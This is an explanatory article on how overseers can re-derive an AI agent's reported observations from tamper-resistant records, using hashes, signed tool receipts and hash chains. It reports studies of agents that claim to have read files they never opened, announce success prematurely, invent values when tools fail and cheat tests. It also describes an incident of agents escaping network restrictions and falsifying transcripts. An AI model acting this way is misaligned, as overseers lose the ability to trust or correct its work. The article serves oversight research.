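# Making an AI agent's evidence reproducible by its human overseer

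## What it means for an agent's evidence to be reproducible

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software. It queries databases, edits files and runs tests, then reports what it did and found. The overseer is the person who must decide whether to rely on that work. The agent's evidence is reproducible when the overseer can derive each reported observation again from the data the agent's tools returned, using software the agent did not supply. Police forces, software distributors and scientists developed versions of this idea before AI agents existed, because they also needed to check a result without taking its producer's word for it.

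### From tool call to report

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop." An LLM is a large language model. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It produces a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read. The model then makes another request or writes its answer.

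Each such request is a tool call. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page (2026), part of a published standard for connecting models to outside software, gives an example. The call consists of a tool's name, `get_weather`, and an argument, the location "New York". The result consists of a few lines of text (72°F, partly cloudy) and a flag that shows whether an error occurred. A program called the client sends the call to the tool and passes the result to the model. The client receives the result before the model does, so it can save an unaltered copy. The raw output is the bytes the tool returned, before any model has read or summarised them. A model's summary of the result, such as "Mild weather in New York", is not raw output.

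When a provider runs an agent's tools, the overseer can store only what the provider passes on. Anthropic, for example, can run web search and code execution on its own servers, often several times in a row, and the customer's application receives the calls and results afterwards.

The record is the stored sequence of an agent's tool calls, raw outputs and files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a report as the full account an agent gives of its work at some point in a conversation, and a claim as any checkable statement in that account. The record and the report differ in who writes them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that the software around an agent logs each tool call as it happens, while the agent writes the report itself.

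The overseer could read the whole record, but few people do, largely because of its length. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report and asked to list the kinds of action behind it scored about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Some omission is unavoidable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. But someone who reads only the report has very little to check it against. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports they examined.

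*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who review agent-written code conventionally get the changed lines and the agent's own description, but not the history of what the agent ran and abandoned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) finds that even where the history is available, the evidence for any one decision is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. Outsiders often get even less. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or step-by-step traces needed to reproduce a run.

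Even the agent may no longer have the raw output. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents replace their history with summaries. Anthropic also recommends clearing old tool results as one of the safest ways to save space. An agent may also delegate work to sub-agents, each of which can process tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and return a summary of one or two thousand. These methods make sense for getting the work done, but an overseer who asks the agent where a number came from may get an answer based on a summary of a summary.

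### Re-derivation and ordinary tools

Re-derivation means obtaining a reported observation again from the raw output, without relying on the agent. British police have long had a similar rule. In *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence*, Williams (2012) tells investigators to record everything they do to digital evidence, so that an independent third party could repeat the steps and reach the same result. Where possible, investigators preserve a full copy of a device, because operating systems change stored data, sometimes without the user noticing.

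Software distributors have a stricter standard. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* requires that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions be able to produce a bit-for-bit identical copy of the finished program. For an agent's observation, the overseer usually only needs to be able to get from the stored output to the reported value, without repeating the agent's work.

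The overseer must make that step with ordinary tools, meaning software that the overseer already has and trusts and that the agent did not supply, such as a text search, a spreadsheet or a hash utility. Where the software comes from matters more than how powerful it is. If the agent supplies a script that prints the reported number, running it shows only that the script prints that number, which it could do without opening any file. The overseer could read the script first, which is fine for ten lines, but checking a thousand lines is harder than the original job of checking the number. Estes and colleagues want reviewers to know whether each check an agent ran came from the project's own tests or from a script the agent wrote.

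### Seven of 200 payments

Suppose a company asks an agent to look into a day's payments. The agent requests the list from the company's payment service, and the client saves the raw output as a file, `payments.csv`, with one payment per line:

```
P-0118,2026-11-30,42.00,paid
P-0119,2026-11-30,310.50,failed
P-0120,2026-11-30,19.99,paid
```

The client also computes the file's hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function produces from the file's contents. The Law Society of Scotland compares a hash to a digital fingerprint, because a changed file no longer matches its old hash. The agent then reports, "Seven of 200 payments failed."

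The overseer opens a terminal and types one line:

```
grep -c failed payments.csv
```

`grep` is a text-search program that comes with most Unix-like systems, and its `-c` option counts matching lines. The command prints 7. The overseer can get the 200 by counting lines or looking at the bottom of a spreadsheet. The overseer also runs a hash utility on the file and gets the same string that the client computed.

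These checks take perhaps a minute and show that seven lines of the stored file contain the word "failed", that the file has 200 lines, and that its contents have not changed since the client computed the hash. Anyone else with the file will get the same numbers whenever they run the checks. The results do not depend on whether the agent counted carefully or guessed when it wrote its sentence.

These checks still leave some questions unanswered, though. The matching hash can reveal only changes made after the client computed it, so if someone altered the file beforehand, the hashes would still match. This is why the Law Society of Scotland insists on hashing a drive before any analysis starts. The search counts lines with "failed" anywhere in them, so in a file with a notes column, a successful payment marked "earlier attempt failed" would add one to the count. With only seven matching lines,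 the overseer can read them to check. The file might cover the wrong day, or come from a test system with invented customers. It might also be missing relevant records. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records before an analysis, which changes the population the analysis describes. If the agent had asked the payment service to leave out payments with missing fields, "of 200" would be correct for the file but misleading about the total number of payments that day.

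Counting the failed payments in a file does not show why they failed. An observation states what a tool returned or what a file contains, such as "seven lines have the status 'failed'". "The new software release broke the payments" is an inference. It may be a good one, but the overseer cannot confirm it by searching the file. Estes and colleagues would label an agent's reasoning as its explanation, so that readers don't mistake it for observed fact.

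A claim can sound like an observation without being one. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe, the agent reported that all tests passed, but nobody had run a test. The log contained only file reads and text searches over the test files. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) instructs an auditing model to accept as evidence only commands with their visible output or a system state that one can inspect directly, and not a summary of success, even one that mentions passing tests.

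### What re-derivation leaves aside

Re-derivation is different from running the agent again. A second run would start from the same request but might take different steps, because language models do not reliably give the same output for the same input. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite work showing that this holds even at "temperature zero", the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next word. The second run might produce "seven" again, or "six" after a different query, and either way the overseer would know little about whether the first report matched what the tools had returned.

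Re-execution means running a single command again and comparing the new result with the old. It doesn't involve the model, but the underlying data may have changed since the first run. For example, customers may have retried some of the failed payments by the evening. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2022) describes a similar problem with research code, where the "same" data source may hold different data by the time someone returns to it. Using the stored file avoids this problem because the overseer searches what the service returned at the time.

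Re-derivation also doesn't explain the agent's decisions. An overseer who wants to know why the agent looked at this day and not the one before can ask it, but the answer will be more generated text. Research that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite has found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that led to its answer. Re-derivation avoids this problem because it doesn't need the agent's reasoning, but an overseer who has confirmed the seven has learned nothing more about the agent's motives or methods.

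Scientific usage is less consistent. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code, steps and conditions, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. Re-derivation is close to reproducibility in this sense, but it is narrower because it concerns one reported observation at a time, and it does not require the agent's code. If the agent had concluded that about 3.5% of the company's payments generally fail, testing that would require replication with payments from other days.

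The overseer might also want to know whether the agent's answer is right, which can require a separate calculation. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a checking model to work out the expected answer from the specification, without following the agent's method. For the payments, this could mean asking the bank. If the bank lists nine failures, the agent's answer is wrong, even though its report of what the payment service returned may be accurate. Re-derivation alone would not catch the error, but it would help the overseer locate it, because the stored file would point to the payment service rather than the agent's counting.

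### The argument in five premises

The case for building agents this way rests on an argument with five premises.

1. The record is a true copy of what the tools returned.
2. The overseer can recompute each reported observation from the record.
3. Each claim comes with a correct link to its source.
4. The reported observations are the relevant ones, and they support the report's conclusion.
5. Someone checks.

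Therefore the overseer can rely on the report without trusting the agent.

In the payments example, the first premise requires that `payments.csv` contain what the payment service sent, byte for byte. The second is that the search prints 7 and the line count gives 200. The third requires that the sentence about seven failures point to this file, and that the file be the export for the right day and system. The fourth requires that failed payments were the right thing to examine, that the agent did not leave out a second file with forty more failures, and that any recommendation it made follows from what it found. The fifth requires that the overseer, or someone the overseer has reason to trust, run the search.

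The argument needs all five premises. The first three let the overseer confirm that the reported observations match what the tools returned. The fourth lets the overseer infer from true statements that the report is sound, and the fifth ensures that the check actually happens.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five related conditions, starting from what an auditor needs in order to decide, after an agent has acted, whether it complied with a policy and who was responsible. The conditions concern recoverable actions, the context of those actions, rules that an auditor can check against the record, a traceable chain of responsibility, and protection of the record against tampering. They overlap mostly with the first two premises of the payment argument. Nian and colleagues treat the integrity of the record as the foundation for everything else, and give the example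 of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data. Nobody could reconstruct what happened from such a log, just as the overseer could not get to seven from an entry like "queried payments, success".

An overseer who checks evidence without trusting the agent still relies on the client that saved the file, `grep`, the hash utility, and the accuracy of the payment service's list. The hope is that these are easier to vouch for than a language model. The search tool is old, simple and the same for every agent, and an engineer can inspect the client once and use it for thousands of runs. Some results require even less trust because they come with a certificate that lets anyone check them from scratch. But a count of failed payments requires a record, because it depends on what a particular service returned on a particular day.

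## How agents' reports differ from what their tools returned

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 described running code even though it had no tool for doing so. An overseer who knows which tools a model has can dismiss such a claim at once. Today's agents do have the tools, and their false claims are harder to spot because they usually appear alongside descriptions of work the agents actually did.

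### Claiming to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents exaggerate the amount of work they did. In their usage, an agent overclaims when it reports work that is missing from its own transcript, such as reading a file it never opened. They built a test suite called OverclaimBench, which consists of five tasks. In each one, the agent reviews a collection of files and writes a short brief:

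- planning a software team's next few weeks of work from 519 documents
- vetting 240 mathematical proofs
- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
- reviewing the configuration of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)

The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection. The billing service, for example, stores full card numbers and returns them to anyone who queries it. Before running any agents, the researchers listed the lines an agent would need to read to find each defect.

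Nothing prevented the agents from finishing, since all the tools worked and even the largest collection would have filled only about three quarters of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. Those eight, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each ran in their developer's own command-line tool. Four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

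Ordinary software measured how much each agent had read. It counted a file as touched if a tool result, requested by either the main agent or a sub-agent, contained at least one line found in no other file in the collection. A file's name in a listing did not count. The rule is still generous, since one run of GPT-5.6-sol read only 57% of the lines but counted as complete because it touched all 240 proofs.

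Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Claude Fable 5 did best, touching every file in 47 of its 100 runs. Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra each did so in 18 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of its 40.

Skipping files can be reasonable if the agent tells the user, but agents disclosed the gap in only 19.6% of incomplete runs. In 52.8% they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both of these misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete runs. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%, whereas Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or claimed a complete review.

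In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one file out of 240 and told the user that it had read all of them in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files, described its review as "not a sample", and missed a defect in one of the 46 files it skipped. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. By contrast, in another run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and described 113 unread ones as the main gap in its account.

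Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the incomplete runs into these groups. It received the agent's finished work and the software's list of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript. To test its consistency, the researchers had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. It gave the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed completeness or only failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. The judge was consistent, but it could have made the same mistake all eight times. The 67.9% figure doesn't depend on the judge.

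The false claims also hid many missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The overclaiming agents probably missed more because they had read less. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to find it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that there were files left to check.

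Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 trials with six of the models, requiring agents to divide the reading among sub-agents in half of the trials and forbidding it in the other half. Sub-agents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell overall, from about 46% of all runs to about 30%, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

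Training has not removed the problem. After o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

These rates come from deliberately difficult tasks. The researchers scattered evidence across large collections of files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. An agent that has to read only three files will probably do much better.

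An overseer with the record could repeat the coverage check without a model, by searching the saved tool outputs for a distinctive line from each file. Within seconds, that search would have exposed Claude Sonnet 5's claim about the 240 proofs. The search would not show whether an agent had understood what it read. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some runs it wrote out the faulty step in its correct form, without noting the change, and then certified the proof. In those runs it also stated that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one it was given.

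### Errors in real coding sessions

Developers' own sessions contain a wider range of errors than OverclaimBench, which tests one kind of claim on tasks the researchers designed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell but misreporting made up a growing share of them, so agents seem to have improved faster at writing code than at describing their work.

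Tang and colleagues could count only the errors that developers noticed and complained about. Yang and colleagues instead compared 435 reports with the records, whether or not anyone had complained. As noted above, 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained an unfaithful claim; 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels. They labelled a claim unfaithful only if the record contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the record supported. A claim did not qualify merely because the agent hadn't tested it. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the 37.24% figure may not hold for private company code.

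Yang and colleagues studied a separate collection of 339 claims to find out what kinds of errors agents make. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then conceded the point. The claims fall into four categories, and a few belong to more than one.

Overstated success accounts for 69.3%. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a code repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (the proposed change the user wanted updated) was unchanged. Another agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program the plugin was supposed to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

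Misreported observations account for 13.3%. An agent created four to-do files in a folder that already had six and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. In another session, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line, which gave the number of files checked and ended "No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but the code checker can print the same summary when it has found errors.

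In 8.3% of the claims, the agent attributed real evidence to the wrong thing. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had run, but on an older version of the software without the fix.

Faulty technical explanations make up 12.4%. For example, an agent investigating silent audio in an app said that one component was producing a silent stream, but any component in the chain could have caused what the agent had observed.

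These percentages cover only errors that users caught, so they probably underrepresent errors that are hard to notice. A user notices immediately when a plugin hangs, but few users check a count of to-do files. Misreported observations could therefore make up more than 13.3% of all errors. Resolving a caught error took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised the means to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

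Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the language model GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the record of the work that preceded it. The four categories guide what it looks for. It extracts checkable claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

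| | FaithDetector | Same model, simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. For example, FaithDetector correctly flagged an agent's claim that a page had "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button. It also wrongly flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file. The command normally creates that file, but the agent hadn't checked afterwards.

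A model given the record can find most unfaithful claims, which suggests that the record usually contains the evidence against them. But FaithDetector missed about one in eight, and an overseer who accepts its verdicts is trusting a second model to read the record correctly. The excerpts may be more useful than the verdicts, because the overseer can look them up in the record.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

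In the studies so far, the tools mostly worked, and the errors came from what the agents did with the results. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model reports when its tool returns nothing usable. Their benchmark has 1,024 items from 16 fictional company systems, such as banking, stock control and medical results. Each item is a request for an exact value, such as an account balance. The software forces the model to call a tool, which returns an unusable result however often the model tries again. Because the accounts and patients are fictional, the model can't have learned the answer in training either.

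A second model sorted the responses. An honest response states that the tool failed. A fabrication gives a value with no caveat, such as a made-up balance of $4,182.30 or garbled output repeated as if it were the answer. An unfaithful refusal gives a false reason for withholding the value, such as a claim that the model can't look up balances. Sethi and colleagues call fabrications and unfaithful refusals dishonest. Their main analysis covers 688 items. They excluded the other 336 because those questions asked for something the tool did not offer, so a refusal on those grounds would have been true.

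The benchmark includes eight types of failure. The rates below are for the "deployment" prompt, which resembles the prompts companies give their agents and includes an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned.

| Failure | Result the model received | Status in the result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | A placeholder in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | Garbled characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
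| Stale | Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | A response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty | No usable data | ok | 8.1% |
| Truncated | A response that ends before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | An error code | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | A notice that the time limit had passed | error | 0.0% |

With an explicit error status, the model never responded dishonestly under this prompt, and under a neutral prompt it did so once in 86 items for each of the two error types. It responded dishonestly more often when the status was "ok" and it had to work out for itself that the result was useless. Returning something in place of the value, even a placeholder, seems to have led to more dishonest responses than leaving an obvious gap. Sethi and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and having the software around the tool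 mark empty or malformed results as errors, but they did not test this.

The researchers tested changes to the prompt. The best one required the model to begin its answer with a status line, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and listed the kinds of result that count as failures. This cut the overall rate of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. Two other prompts told the model to verify the result but gave it no such way to declare failure, and they reduced the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%. The researchers conclude that models need an explicit alternative to answering. They also audited nine widely used software frameworks for building agents and found that none of the standard prompts told the model what to do when a tool fails.

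The status line may lead models to reject good tool results. This experiment could not detect that, because every tool result in the benchmark was unusable and a model that wrote FAILED every time would have got a perfect score. Anyone who adopts the line should also test it on good results. The line is also the model's own statement, not evidence from the tool. An overseer can use it to decide which raw outputs to open first, giving priority to responses without the line, since almost half of those contained fabrications.

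The main model in these tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model that Google released in 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what today's strongest models would do. Three other models, also small or older, also fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one. The difference between open and silent failures will probably last longer than any particular rate, but someone would have to repeat the test on current models to know.

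### Judging a report without judging intent

The findings in these studies don't depend on an agent's motive, although words like "misleading" and "dishonest" suggest one. Smyth and colleagues compare what an agent claimed to have read with what its tools returned. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, study agents that report completing a task when the record of the run does not support it, and they describe this as a mismatch rather than evidence of intentional deception. The benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026) defines deception by what the record establishes and makes no claim about the agent's intent. It also excludes cases where an agent relied on a corrupted tool result and had no reason to recognise the corruption.

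Intent is very hard to establish in a language model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that a false statement is deceptive only if the speaker privately holds an accurate view of the facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why researchers struggle to show this. A change in context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and it is hard to tell whether the model has changed its view or is playing a role. When models certified a faulty proof, the researchers studying them couldn't tell whether the models knew they were describing a different proof from the one in the file. An overseer with a deadline couldn't tell either, but could still open the file and see that the description is wrong.

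Testing whether an agent believes its own report could also create a loophole. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes honesty, where a system states only what it believes, from truthfulness, where it states only what is true. If developers reward a system for certain falsehoods and check only its honesty, the system has an incentive to believe those falsehoods. The paper therefore recommends checking statements against the world. Re-derivation also doesn't require assessing the agent's beliefs, but it is a weaker test because it checks the statement only against the stored output, which may itself be wrong.

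Intent still matters for predicting what an agent will do next. A careless agent will probably make the same sorts of mistakes whether or not anyone checks, but one trying to mislead might learn which claims the overseer checks and put its falsehoods in other claims. Error rates from these studies could therefore be a poor guide to a misleading agent's behaviour.

### Which errors re-derivation would expose

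Re-derivation works best when a report gives a specific value or action, because the overseer can look for it in the record. It is weakest on claims that something works, which are the most common kind in Yang and colleagues' collection of admitted errors. The overseer can confirm from the record that the plugin's test passed, but someone still has to start the plugin to see whether it works. The table assumes that the record is complete and that the overseer looks in the right place.

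| Error | Example | Would re-derivation expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an action that never happened | Claiming to have read 240 files after opening one | Yes. The record has no output from the other 239. |
| Giving a wrong count | 14 to-do files instead of ten | Yes. The overseer can count the files in the listing. |
| Inventing a value after a tool fails | A bank balance of $4,182.30 | Yes. The number is not in the output. |
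| Inventing a reason for refusing | "I am not able to access account balances" | Yes, if the overseer compares the reason with the tool's description and the failed result. |
| Misdescribing a file's contents | Presenting a faulty proof step in its correct form | Yes, if the overseer compares the wording with the file. |
| Reading too much into a check | "All clean", from a summary line that can accompany errors | Partly. The overseer finds the line but must know what it means. |
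| Passing on a bad value | An outdated balance presented as current | Partly. The value matches the output, so only a date or other detail would give it away. |
| Attributing a result to the wrong thing | A health check of an older version | Only if the overseer also checks which version the result belongs to. |
| Leaving out a gap in the work | "Compiled all 221 modules" after opening 136 | Not by checking the claim, which is true. The overseer would have to look for what is missing. |
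| Overstating success | A plugin that passes a test and then hangs | Usually not. The test result is real, and someone has to try the plugin. |
| Giving a faulty explanation | Blaming one audio component without isolating it | No. The overseer can confirm the observations but has to judge the inference. |

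## Keeping a record that the agent cannot write or alter

An overseer can catch an invented bank balance by searching the record only if the record contains what the bank's system returned. If the agent writes the record, a number it misread will probably appear in both the record and the report, and the overseer will find that they match. An agent that can alter the record afterwards can also make them match on purpose.

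The client is better placed than the agent to keep the record, because it can copy each result without interpreting it. How much an agent admits in its own account depends on the model. In the experiments reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), some models passed tests by cheating instead of following the specification. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 84% of its cheating episodes, but Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. The researchers could tell because their record of every action was kept outside the container, the closed-off environment where the agents worked.

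Agents sometimes tamper with records they can reach. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate, found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### What to store

To re-derive the count of seven failed payments out of 200, and to judge what it covers, the overseer would need the following.

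| What to store | What it could show about the payments |
|---|---|
| The call and its arguments | The agent asked the service to leave out payments with missing fields, so "of 200" is not the day's total. |
| The raw output | Seven lines of the file have the status "failed". |
| Errors | A second request timed out, so some payments may be missing. |
| The time of the call | The download came before customers retried their payments in the evening. |
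| Software versions | An update to the payment tool changed what it counts as a failure. |
| File changes | A later command overwrote the downloaded file. |

Research tools often store more than this. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, which runs experiments on agents and saves the instructions, the complete text the model received before each step, its tool definitions and calls, any file changes, and identifiers for the model. The agent has no access to the logging component. An overseer can count failed payments without the complete text, but that text would show whether the model still had the raw output or only a summary when it wrote the report.

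Saving that text at every step repeats a lot of material. If each of 50 tool results takes up 10 kilobytes and stays in the conversation, the copies add up to almost 13 megabytes, compared with half a megabyte for the results alone. The client can avoid this by saving each result once and referring to it by its hash.

### A receipt, step by step

The overseer also needs some assurance that a stored result came from the tool. A receipt is a signed entry, made by the software that runs the tool, stating which call it made and what came back. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that produces one for every tool call. Suppose a user asks about emails from Alice, and the email tool finds three. The receipt has these fields:

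| Field | Content for this search |
|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier for the receipt |
| `tool_name` | The email search tool |
| `input_hash` | A hash of the arguments |
| `output_hash` | A hash of the raw output |
| `result_count` | 3 |
| `facts` | Details from the emails, such as Alice's name and a subject line |
| `timestamp_ms` | The time of the call |
| `duration_ms` | How long the call took, here 150 milliseconds |
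| `signature` | A code computed from `id`, `tool_name`, `input_hash`, `output_hash` and `timestamp_ms` |

NabaOS runs the search and hashes the arguments and the raw output with SHA-256, a standard hash function. A fixed program for each tool then counts the results and extracts facts such as senders, prices and dates. Next, NabaOS uses a method called HMAC to compute a signature from several of these fields and a secret key. Nobody can feasibly produce the signature without the key. NabaOS stores the receipt and gives the model the raw output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.

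The model writes its answer and labels each claim with its type and the receipt that supports it. The types include direct observation, inference, testimony from an outside source, and knowledge that something is absent. Basu takes them from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified sources of knowledge. To check the direct observation "Alice sent you 3 emails", a program looks up the receipt, verifies its signature and compares the claimed number with `result_count`. For "no emails were found", it checks that the count is zero. For "Alice seems stressed", it can check only that there are emails from Alice, and the user sees the claim marked as an inference.

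Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the paper's signature formula omits `result_count`, `facts` and `duration_ms`. Someone who could edit the stored receipt could therefore change the 3 to a 5 without invalidating the signature. The formula does include the output's hash, so an overseer can hash the stored output, check that the result equals `output_hash`, and recount the emails. The overseer needs the raw output for this, because emails can't be counted from a hash. It would be simpler for developers to sign every field.

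To test the system, Basu built a benchmark of 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. A third were clean. In the rest, Basu inserted errors into otherwise correct answers, with 200 examples of each of six error types.

| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "No results" when the tool had returned some | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as the wrong sender | 89.1% |
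| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct observation | 82.3% |
| A cited web page that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types are equally common and their rates average 87%. The 94.2% is also lower than expected, since looking up a nonexistent receipt should always fail. The software presumably missed the other cases earlier, when picking out the claim from the agent's prose.

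Detecting disguised inferences depends partly on the model labelling its own claims honestly. The model must also provide the labels, which Claude models did about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The errors are also artificial, and Basu acknowledges that real ones may be subtler. For instance, an agent might paraphrase an email misleadingly but get every number right.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which the title of Basu's paper refers to, can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. But they take minutes per query, and a model that runs correctly can still produce a false statement. Receipts address this second problem, but only when the developer controls the software that runs the tools. When the tools run elsewhere, NabaOS opens the cited web pages and repeats calculations instead.

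### Who can check a signature, and who can forge one

HMAC uses the same key to create a signature and to check it. This works well enough when one company does both. But if the company gives the key to an outside auditor, the auditor can forge receipts as well as check them. In a dispute over a receipt, the signature would not show whether the company or the auditor had created it.

A public-key signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key, which creates signatures, and publishes a public key, which can only check them. Any number of auditors can therefore check receipts without being able to forge them.

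*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a system in which a separate program passes messages between the agent's software and its tools, and signs a receipt for each call using a public-key method called Ed25519. This program holds the private key because the agent may install plugins or run code that could search the agent's process for secrets. The program also removes the key from the settings that the tools inherit when they start.

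The receipts record separately whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, which logs often combine. A call that the tool rejected for bad arguments never ran. A call that crashed halfway gets a receipt showing that it ran and failed, because it may have changed something before the crash. The program correctly classified all 40 test calls, ten for each of four outcomes, and rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered.

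Epistemic Guard was much less accurate at comparing receipts with what agents wrote. In a test with 60 live responses, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound responses. Six of the false alarms involved tool names it did not recognise, and the other seven involved sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed". Unlike checking a signature, which is a calculation with a definite answer, matching a sentence to a receipt requires some understanding of the sentence.

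Two conditions of Maxwell's design are easy to violate. The agent must be able to act only through the program, since a command typed directly into a shell would leave no receipt. If the private key is in a file on the same computer, the program should also run under its own user account or in a container, so that the agent's code cannot read the file.

Even then, whoever holds the private key can sign a false receipt. This matters little to a company checking its own agent, but a customer or regulator may not want to take the company's word. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format in which the caller can add a second signature to the same record. Forging a doubly signed receipt would require both keys.

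### Chaining the entries

Signatures protect individual receipts, but an overseer also needs to know whether the collection is complete. A hash chain helps by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

- *h*₁ = H(entry 1)
- *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2)
- *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

H is the hash function. Suppose the payments agent made three calls, and the last one found forty more failures in a second payment system. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

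| Entry | What happened | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
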